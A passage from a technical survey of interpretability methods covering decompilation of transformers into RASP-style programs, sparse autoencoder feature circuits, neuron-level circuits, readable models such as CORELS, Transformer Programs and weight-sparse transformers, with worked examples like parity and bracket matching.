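The current token is 23, at position 7. The second "select" finds the position whose previous token was 23, which is position 3. The program retrieves the token there, 6, and outputs it. A special rule for the separator makes the program start its output with the first number on the list, and a constant added to the scores favours the end marker when no other token has a high score.

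The program also suggests why the numbers have to be distinct. If 23 appeared twice on the list, the second "select" would find two positions, and "aggregate" would mix the tokens that follow them. Transformers in the same study failed to generalise when they had to copy strings with many repeats. Interpretability researchers call the program's two-step mechanism an induction head and have also found it in real language models. However, Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short RASP program.

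A circuit would describe the copying mechanism less well than the program does. Circuits usually apply to one input template and length, and the number to be retrieved could be anywhere on the list, so the circuit would need connections from every position. The program replaces these connections with one "select". It also leaves out which head or layer does the copying. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds to find the most frequent letter, they got seven different pruned graphs but only one program. But anyone who wants to edit a particular network would still need its graph.

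The method can also detect differences in mechanism that barely affect the outputs. In a harder copying task, single symbols could repeat but no pair of neighbouring symbols could. At step 3,300 of training, the transformer compared the current token and the one before it in two separate "select" operations and added their scores, so a position had to match both to get the highest score. By the end, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single "select" compared these triples. Both versions were over 99% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150, so a surrogate fitted only to outputs could hardly have distinguished them.

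### Parity in D-RASP

Attention computes averages, so a network has to compute counts indirectly. For example, the program for brackets nested up to four deep computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker appears exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.

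The same idea gives a short D-RASP program for parity on strings up to any fixed length:

```
share      = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
odd        = element_wise(f, share, position)
prediction = softmax(odd)
```

The string 10110 has six tokens, including the start marker, and half of them are ones. The function *f* computes the number of tokens from the position, multiplies 1/2 by 6 to get 3, and gives the higher score to "odd".

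This program is short only because *f* can be any function. For strings of up to 150 bits, *f* has to return the right answer for 11,476 combinations of length and number of ones, and the program would have the same three lines if *f* just listed those answers. With a different *f*, the same lines would check whether the number of ones is prime. A limit on the number of lines can't distinguish these programs, because they differ only in *f*. The library of primitives has no element-wise function that takes a remainder, so a person would have to interpret *f*.

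One of the decompiled networks recognises strings that consist of an even number of *a*'s. Its program finds the position of the start marker and passes both that position and the current one to an element-wise function that no primitive matched. The function's output alternates between allowing the string to end and forbidding it. The program matches the network on every test input. A reader can see from it that the network checks whether the length is even, but not how the MLP does this.

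The three-line program is consistent with the proof that C-RASP can't express parity. Huang and colleagues show that D-RASP is exactly as powerful as C-RASP if its programs can't use positions, can use only certain values as matrix entries, and must round every result to a fixed number of binary digits. With eight digits, a string of 256 bits has more possible shares of ones than there are rounded values, so rounding makes some odd counts indistinguishable from even ones. Without rounding, the parity program wouldn't need positions, because dividing the share of ones by the share of the start marker gives the number of ones.

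The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained on parity doesn't seem to use this program. It was 93.9% accurate on training lengths and 63.2% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%. The method could not decompile this transformer. D-RASP can express parity at these lengths, so the dialect's limits alone don't explain why decompilation failed.

### When decompilation fails

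Huang and colleagues regard a failure like this as a finding about the network. They think a network that doesn't generalise probably relies on heuristics that no short program can express, so there is nothing to extract. Their results for algorithmic tasks fit this view well. They accept that the method can also fail when the network does run a short algorithm, but say this appears to be uncommon.

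Five of the 14 networks that generalised on formal languages could not be decompiled, which suggests that such failures may not be so rare. One of the five recognises a language that C-RASP can't express, so theory predicted that decompilation would fail, but also that the network would not generalise. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings for this language were too easy.

Short programs exist for the other four languages. One consists of strings without three zeros in a row, which a program can recognise by looking back two positions. Another consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, even though the network was 100% accurate at all tested lengths. Changing the 4 in the depth-4 program's threshold to a 3 would make the program work for depth 3. It would be strange if the depth-3 network were the only one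 of these four without a short algorithm, although this doesn't prove that it runs that program.

The failures in the main experiments all involved the linear layer-norm assumption, which replaces division by the standard deviation with constants. No version of these networks reached the threshold at that stage. This shows that the networks depend on layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't represent, but it doesn't show that they have no short algorithm. There is some evidence that they have none, because when Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%.

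Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on which inputs the program must match it on. Six networks were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but failed on long inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on lengths of up to 50, they could decompile three of the six. Those three have a compact description on the inputs where they work, but the original test missed it because it also required a match on inputs where their behaviour was erratic. The other three still could not be decompiled, which is better evidence that their mechanisms are complicated than the original result was.

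Generalisation and decompilation do not always coincide across random seeds either. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had allowed generalisation. On the task that interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten generalised, but the method decompiled two. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, all ten generalised, but the method decompiled only seven.

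A successful decompilation is therefore better evidence than a failed one. Most short programs would not match a given network on 90% of long inputs, so a match is unlikely to be an accident. A failure may come from the network, the treatment of layer normalisation, the search for connections to prune, or the range of inputs. Running the method on networks that contain a known program could help separate these causes. Tracr could supply such networks, but its design ignores layer normalisation, so they would not test the step at which the trained networks failed. A better test would use networks with layer normalisation and a program planted in their weights.

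## Sparse feature circuits

Even if a whole language model doesn't reduce to a short RASP program, a small circuit inside it may be enough for one narrow task, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Many earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, which are hard to interpret because each has many functions. Single neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

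In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from learned features instead. Their paper introduced this class of explanations, and later work has revised both the features and the reasons for using them.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce another network's activations. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

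$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i\cdot x + b_i),\qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Each hidden unit corresponds to one feature. The number *fᵢ* is how strongly the feature is active, and *vᵢ* is its direction, a vector of length 1. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its *fᵢ*, plus a constant vector. The list of directions is called the dictionary. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as *x* has dimensions.

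With so many directions available, there are countless ways to write *x* as a sum. The training objective favours those with few active features:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most of the *fᵢ* to zero. This is the same trade-off between disagreement and complexity as in the general problem of finding a simpler model, applied to one layer's activations.

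The objective doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, and an autoencoder can minimise it on any activations, even those of a network with random weights. Marks and colleagues tested interpretability separately by asking machine-learning researchers to rate units of Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features scored 52.8 on average, and randomly chosen neurons scored 32.6. Features with a large effect on the task under study averaged 62.3 in one experiment and 81.5 in another.

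The error term, ε = *x* − *x̂*, is the part of *x* that the features miss. It made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in these autoencoders. Even a small error can make the network's predictions much worse. In one layer, the reconstruction captured 96% of the variance of the residual stream, yet substituting it for the real activations raised the model's loss by 0.58, which is like multiplying the probability of each correct next token by 0.56. In an earlier layer, the reconstruction captured only 85%, but the loss rose less, by 0.45.

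### From features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer. They rewrote each activation as its features plus its error term. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but lets researchers set each feature and error term by hand at each token position. These variables are the possible nodes of the circuit.

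To find the nodes that matter for verb agreement, they compared sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. One pair is "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". The first calls for "does" and the second for "do". Let *m* be the log-probability of "do" minus that of "does". The effect of a node *a* is the change in *m* when the network reads the first sentence but *a* takes its value from the second:

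$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_1 \mid a = a_2\big) - m(x_1)$$

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the node's values on the two sentences. A separate run for each of the many thousands of nodes would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_2 - a_1)$$

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has the value 3 on "athlete" and 0 on "athletes", and *m* falls by 0.2 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect is −0.2 × (0 − 3) = 0.6. A single gradient underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between the two values. They kept every node whose average effect over many sentence pairs exceeded a threshold in absolute value.

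The method scores edges similarly. Suppose the same feature feeds a later one. The later feature rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the earlier one, and *m* falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in the later one. Changing the earlier feature by −3 then raises *m* by −3 × 0.5 × −0.1 = 0.15 along this edge. For edges that skip over an attention block or an MLP, the method subtracts the effect that passes through the nodes in between. It keeps the edges that score above a second threshold.

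### Agreement across a clause

Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit for the athlete sentences small enough to annotate by hand, so they set the node threshold at 0.1, which left 86 nodes. The circuit has two pathways. In the first, features in the embeddings and MLPs that respond to a singular or plural subject directly promote verbs of the same number. The second starts with the same features and also includes features that are active at the word "that", where the relative clause begins. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in information about the subject's number, which then reaches features that promote singular or plural verbs.

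More than 85% of the circuit's features also appear in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase comes between subject and verb. The model seems to handle the two constructions in much the same way, although a linguist would distinguish them. This would be hard to learn from the outputs, since the verb is correct in both cases.

To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit *C* to its average value and recorded the average of *m*, signed so that a higher value means better performance:

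$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

The empty set stands for a model with all nodes at their averages. A circuit that preserves all of the model's performance scores 1.

The 86-node circuit scores only 0.21, so the two pathways account for about a fifth of the model's performance on these sentences. Over four sentence types, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on average, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Averaging seems to obscure how much harder the athlete sentences are. These scores were computed with the first two layers intact, because nodes there often respond to specific words that may not occur in the test sentences.

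Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison with neurons isn't quite fair. An error term counts as one node, though it is a whole vector that can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons.

### What the error terms mean

An error term is the part of an activation that the explanatory class can't express. By definition, features and error terms add up to the exact activation for any dictionary, even an empty one, whose circuits would consist entirely of uninterpretable error terms. An exact decomposition is therefore not evidence that the features are good. Their quality depends on how much of the effect passes through them.

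When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits' best possible faithfulness dropped sharply. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Even with every error node in place, setting just a few of the circuit's features to their averages eliminated the model's performance, so the error nodes alone were not enough for the task.

An error node with a large effect shows where the missing computation is, but not what it does. The node might contain features too rare for the autoencoder to learn, or information that has no fixed direction. This is still more informative than a decision tree, whose failures show up only as wrong outputs. Marks and colleagues also noticed that in circuits built from better autoencoders, a smaller share of the effect passed through error nodes, and they suggest using this share to compare autoencoders.

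### Removing a bias from a classifier

Feature circuits can also be used to correct a model. LIME could show that a classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves, but its list of weighted patches offers no way to remove that reliance. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes such reliance by deleting features.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes a classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels couldn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers inspected the texts on which each feature was most active, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. One of the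 55 was active on words related to women in biographies of women.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

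SHIFT used no balanced labels but performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues couldn't apply it to neurons, because they could interpret almost none of the neurons with large effects. Instead, they used the balanced labels to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender predictions and removed them, which worked much less well than SHIFT.

This is good evidence that people can act on their interpretations of the features. But the people who judged the features had designed the biased dataset, so they knew that gender was the problem. Someone outside the project might have found it harder to tell which features to delete.

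Marks and colleagues also grouped texts automatically by the model's internal state and built circuits for thousands of the groups. In one group, the next word was always "to". Its circuit contained two mechanisms that barely overlap, one for words that take "to" directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for words that take an object first, as in "They asked us to". This analysis doesn't require anyone to guess a mechanism beforehand, but Marks and colleagues had no systematic way to evaluate the circuits.

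### Which concepts a feature can isolate

A circuit can contain only features in the dictionary, and the form of the autoencoder limits what those features can be. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derived these limits for three common types of autoencoder.

In every type, the encoder computes a score *wᵢ · x* + *bᵢ* for each feature. It then replaces the vector of scores with the nearest point in an allowed set, or does something close to this. A ReLU autoencoder, the type described above, allows all vectors without negative entries, so it replaces negative scores with zero. A TopK autoencoder also requires at most *k* nonzero entries, so it keeps only the *k* highest scores. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

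The allowed set determines each feature's receptive field, the region of activation space where the feature is active. A ReLU feature is active where *wᵢ · x* + *bᵢ* > 0, which is one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold only shifts the boundary. For either kind of feature to be active on only one concept, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature also has to score higher than most other features. Each comparison with another feature adds a flat boundary, so the receptive field can have many sides. If the constants *bᵢ* are zero, doubling *x* doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction of *x* matters. Using TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because *k* is fixed, that every concept needs the same number of active features.

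A flat boundary limits which values a single feature can isolate, even when the network represents them linearly. Suppose a network stores temperature along a single direction, with "cold" at 1, "warm" at 2 and "hot" at 3. A feature in a ReLU autoencoder can be active for "hot" alone or "cold" alone, but not for "warm" alone, because "warm" lies between the other two.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with known concepts. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. TopK's scores were similar for both clusters and not very good for either.

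In another test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK's reconstructions captured 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small *k* worked for all five. The other autoencoders adjusted the number of active features to each cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an autoencoder without these two limits. It scores features by the distance from *x* to learned points and divides a fixed total of activation among the features. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both two-dimensional clusters. It was also better than the other three autoencoders at isolating parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, and image classes in a vision model.

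SpaDE was built for data of this kind, so its success on the artificial clusters isn't surprising. It also assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another. The tests used labelled, mutually exclusive concepts, and a high F1 doesn't show that the network uses a concept in its computation. The results are still strong evidence that two autoencoders can find different features in the same activations just because their forms differ.

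### Several features at once

Combinations of features can isolate concepts that single features can't. Two ReLU features, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, are active together only for "warm". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a finite set of data points, some group of jointly active ReLU features can isolate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's points contains no other data point. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains those points and the straight line between any two points in the region. No group of features, however large, can isolate "cold or hot", because "warm" lies in its hull.

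Under this condition, ReLU features can isolate parity, but only with a very large number of features. Suppose an autoencoder works directly on strings of ten bits, and we want a group of features that are all active on every string with an odd number of ones, but not all active on any string with an even number. Each even string must then have a score of zero or less on at least one feature in the group.

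One feature can exclude only one even string. Suppose it excluded two. Flipping a bit in which they differ gives two odd strings, and each bit position has the same sum across the odd pair as across the even pair. Because scores are linear in the bits, the two pairs must have the same total score. This is impossible, since both odd strings need positive scores and both even strings score zero or less. The group therefore needs a feature for each of the 512 even strings, which makes it almost as unwieldy as the decision tree with 1,024 leaves.

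A trained network may store the parity along one direction in a later layer, and a single feature would then be enough to represent it. That feature would show that the network has computed the parity by that layer, but the computation would have to appear in the rest of the circuit.

### Curved families of concepts

Days of the week, colours and years raise a further difficulty because their values are ordered. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in one such value. The days lay around a loop, and other concepts formed curves or curved surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" activations, the model's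 output probabilities changed smoothly. The shape therefore seems to affect the model's behaviour and isn't just an artefact of plotting.

A few features are enough to represent a loop, but using more can lower the training loss. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every day exactly, with an average total activation of about 1.27. Seven features, one pointing at each day, also reconstruct them exactly, with a total of 1. Lower total activation means a lower penalty, so an autoencoder with room in its dictionary should learn one feature per day. The reader would then see seven separate concepts, with no sign that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday.

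Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of features represents the whole curve. In "shattering", separate features cover separate pieces of it. In "dilution", the curve is spread across many overlapping features, and no small group represents all of it. With artificial data made by adding up four known shapes at a time, capture was best when about four features were active per input. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

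They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and usually found dilution. As more features were added to the group, the share of a curve's variance they could explain levelled off only when the group had well over as many features as the dimensions the curve occupied. To represent years, most autoencoders learned some features that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Together, these features preserve the order of the years fairly well, but none of them represents it alone.

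Bhalla and colleagues suggest that several disappointing results with autoencoders may arise because autoencoders divide a curve of activations into separate features. Two training runs may find different features because they divide the same curve differently. Adjusting one feature may have erratic effects because it moves the activation off the curve. This explanation is plausible, though other causes could produce the same failures.

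Researchers can try to regroup the features afterwards. Features of the same curve often point in different directions, so comparing directions doesn't help much. Bhalla and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or separately, after accounting for all the others. The resulting groups included known families such as temperature and colour, and an unfamiliar one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The paper calls this kind of regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

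These findings count against the idea that every concept has one direction. They don't refute the broader form of the linear representation hypothesis, which requires only that a feature lie in a linear subspace. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. But the autoencoder's basic unit is a single direction, so it can't represent the plane as one object.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

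Several later projects build circuits with transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder also has a large, sparse hidden layer, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs one activation. Cross-layer transcoders extend this to several layers. These methods are still based on the assumption that the network's own neurons are unsuitable units, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

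Their argument starts with what counts as a neuron. An MLP's neurons lie between its two matrices, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In the comparison by Marks and colleagues, a "neuron" was a coordinate of an output vector or of the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on those coordinates separately, so there is little reason to expect a feature to line up with one.

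Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. Circuits made of the MLPs' hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Using hidden activations removed most, but not all, of the advantage of autoencoder features.

A better way of estimating effects, RelP, removed the rest. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, for example by treating the attention weights as constants. The resulting model is linear, and its gradient gives the estimated effects in one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the performance. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit on the original model, so the linear approximation only affected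 which neurons they chose. They found similar results on two Gemma 2 models.

They also looked for readable steps in how Llama's chat version names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength altered the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

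The six groups match those earlier researchers found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. The match is partly due to selection, because Arora and colleagues knew those groups when they chose 23 of 257 neurons. The interventions are better evidence, since a neuron's description doesn't guarantee that changing the neuron will have the expected effect.

These results undermine one of the main arguments for learned features, that circuits of neurons are too large. Neurons also have no error terms and require no extra training. The case for learned features now depends more on whether people find them easier to interpret. The ratings from Marks and colleagues don't settle this, because they also compared features with output coordinates rather than with the neurons inside the MLPs. The neuron row in the SHIFT results has the same limitation, so repeating SHIFT with those inner neurons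 would be a useful test.

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit, though small, still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also tested the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. The circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain attention, which keeps running as in the full model.

### Units made from weights

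Autoencoders and neuron circuits both take their units from a network's activations. Units can also come from its weights. Some researchers train networks with sparse weights from the start, but Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, begin with an ordinary trained network. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. For an input *h*, this gives

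$$hW \approx \sum_i (h\cdot A_i)\,B_i$$

where *Aᵢ* is a column of *A* and *Bᵢ* is a row of *B*. Each term in the sum is a unit that reads from a few coordinates of the input and writes to a few coordinates of the output. Researchers can rank and remove these units just as they would features.

Yan and colleagues compared this decomposition with transcoders and another method on models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 27 billion parameters. They matched the methods by how well each replacement preserved the model's predictions before any pruning. At equal quality, the decomposition's circuits generally needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. The decomposition also used less than 1% of the data the other methods needed for training. Fewer connections should make a circuit easier to trace, but they don't show what its units mean. The product *AB* also only approximates *W*, so the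 explanation again leaves out the difference *W* − *AB*.

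## Training networks to fit a readable class

In the methods described so far, a researcher starts with a finished network and looks for a readable model that matches it. A researcher can also choose the readable class first and train a network to stay inside it, or close to it. This makes a match much easier to establish, but the restriction may make the network less accurate, and the network may work differently from the ones people use.

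### Readable models in place of explained ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read, instead of black boxes with separate explanations. She reasons that if a readable explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. So an explanation of a black box that people still need must be wrong for some inputs, and its users may not know which. This argument works best against global surrogates, because a rule with a proven range, such as the advice on an explanation card, can be exactly right within that range.

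Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. She objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that age and criminal history correlate with race. A linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

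She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but the two had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

$$\text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

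This is the general problem of finding a simpler model, except that the model has to match what happened to people rather than a network's outputs, so there is no other model for it to be faithful to.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives a stricter version that requires anyone deploying a black box to first prove that no such model exists. The survey predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions.

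### When the restriction costs accuracy

Both proposals matter most if readable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks some kinds of readability are possible there without losing accuracy.

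Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, used standard learning theory to work out when a trade-off should appear. They divide a learned classifier's error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error of any model in the class. The estimation error is the additional error from using a finite sample to choose a model. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error because fewer models are available to fit the noise.

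Suppose the best network is wrong on 2% of cases and the best readable model on 4%. With little data, estimation might add 6 percentage points to the network's error and 1 to the readable model's, so the readable model has the lower error, at 5% compared with 8%. With plenty of data, both additions shrink towards zero and the network has the lower error.

Restricting a learner to one class of models can greatly help or hurt, depending on whether the class suits the problem. For ten-bit parity, a learner restricted to trees with 15 single-bit tests will be wrong on at least 49.6% of strings, however much data it has. A learner restricted to parities of some subset of the bits can represent the function exactly, and a dozen random strings are usually enough to identify the subset. An unrestricted learner would have to see all 1,024 strings to be sure of the function.

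A restriction can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with three clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins conditions with "and". If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can always learn a formula in this form. An efficient algorithm can learn the same formula if it is rewritten as a list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold, although this takes more data. The list is also hard to read, because even for ten bits it can draw on 8,000 different conditions.

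### Transformer Programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricted transformers so that each one corresponds exactly to a RASP-style program. Every position in the sequence holds a fixed set of named variables, starting with the token and its position, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream.

Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A table gives the single key value that each query value matches. The head attends to the nearest matching position, or to the first position if nothing matches, and copies the value there into a new variable. Other heads count the matches instead. Each MLP reads two variables and writes a new one, so a table listing the output for every combination of inputs describes it completely.

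Gradient descent can't directly choose between reading the token and reading the position, because the choice is discrete. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability for each option. During training, the network uses random blends of the options, which gradually become closer to single choices. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the network into Python code. The code is perfectly faithful by construction, since it computes exactly what this final network computes.

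In a simple test, the network read alternating letters and numbers and had to recall which number had followed a given letter. With two layers of one head each, it made no errors on unseen sequences. Its two heads together form an induction head. Decompiling an ordinary transformer to D-RASP revealed the same mechanism.

The researchers also tried seven standard tasks on short inputs:

| Task | Maximum length | Accuracy |
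|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 8 | 99.8% |
| Count how often each token occurs | 8 | 100% |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 8 | 98.4% |
| Sort | 8 | 99.8% |
| List tokens by frequency | 8 | 75.7% |
| Check brackets of one type | 16 | 99.3% |
| Check brackets of two types | 16 | 99.1% |

Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. The gap widened with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find. The approximation error for those tasks was therefore zero.

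The restricted network reached an F1 score of 76.1 out of 100 on a more realistic task, labelling names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. A small ordinary transformer trained on the same sentences scored 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most common label scored 66.2.

Exact code isn't always easy to understand. A smaller network that also sorted with over 99% accuracy became a program of about 300 lines, not counting the weights that turn its variables into outputs. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, a heuristic that works for short strings. A hand-written RASP program can sort with two layers and one head. Friedman and colleagues concede that the learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of features instead of single algorithms.

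Parity was not among the tasks, but it fits this class easily. One head counts the ones, and an MLP's table gives "odd" or "even" for each count. For strings of up to 16 bits, the table needs only 17 entries. A reader would see that only the number of ones matters, and could notice that the answers alternate.

### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed a looser restriction. Their transformers can compute with ordinary real numbers, but most of the weights must be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share of non-zero weights during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter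 of the activations non-zero.

The models learned to predict Python code. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss with every other node fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

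At comparable pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. Some of this difference may come from measuring size mainly by the number of edges. Ten nodes feeding ten others add 100 edges to a dense circuit, whatever those nodes do, while in a sparse circuit most of the 100 weights are zero. Coordinates of the residual stream are also poor units for ordinary networks, as Arora and colleagues found for the similar coordinates of MLP outputs. A dense model might look simpler in units that suit it better.

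The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from that position. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes.

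A second circuit decides whether to close one list or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two among a hundred give only 0.02, so the circuit misses the nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake on long nested lists, and the full model did. The D-RASP program for nested brackets avoids the mistake by comparing the share of brackets with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate as the text gets longer.

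### Are these circuits faithful?

The averaging test shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving everything else running. Performance became much worse, so the model needs those nodes.

Neither test shows that the nodes play the same role in the circuit as in the full model. The search rewards a circuit for solving the task, not for matching the full model's activations, so it could find a solution that the model doesn't use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits differ from the model's real computation.

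Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires the output to be preserved when irrelevant nodes take any value they had on other training text, not just their average. It also requires values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The successful prediction about long lists is better evidence for the bracket circuit than the averaging test, because it concerned the full model and inputs outside the task. However, the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple.

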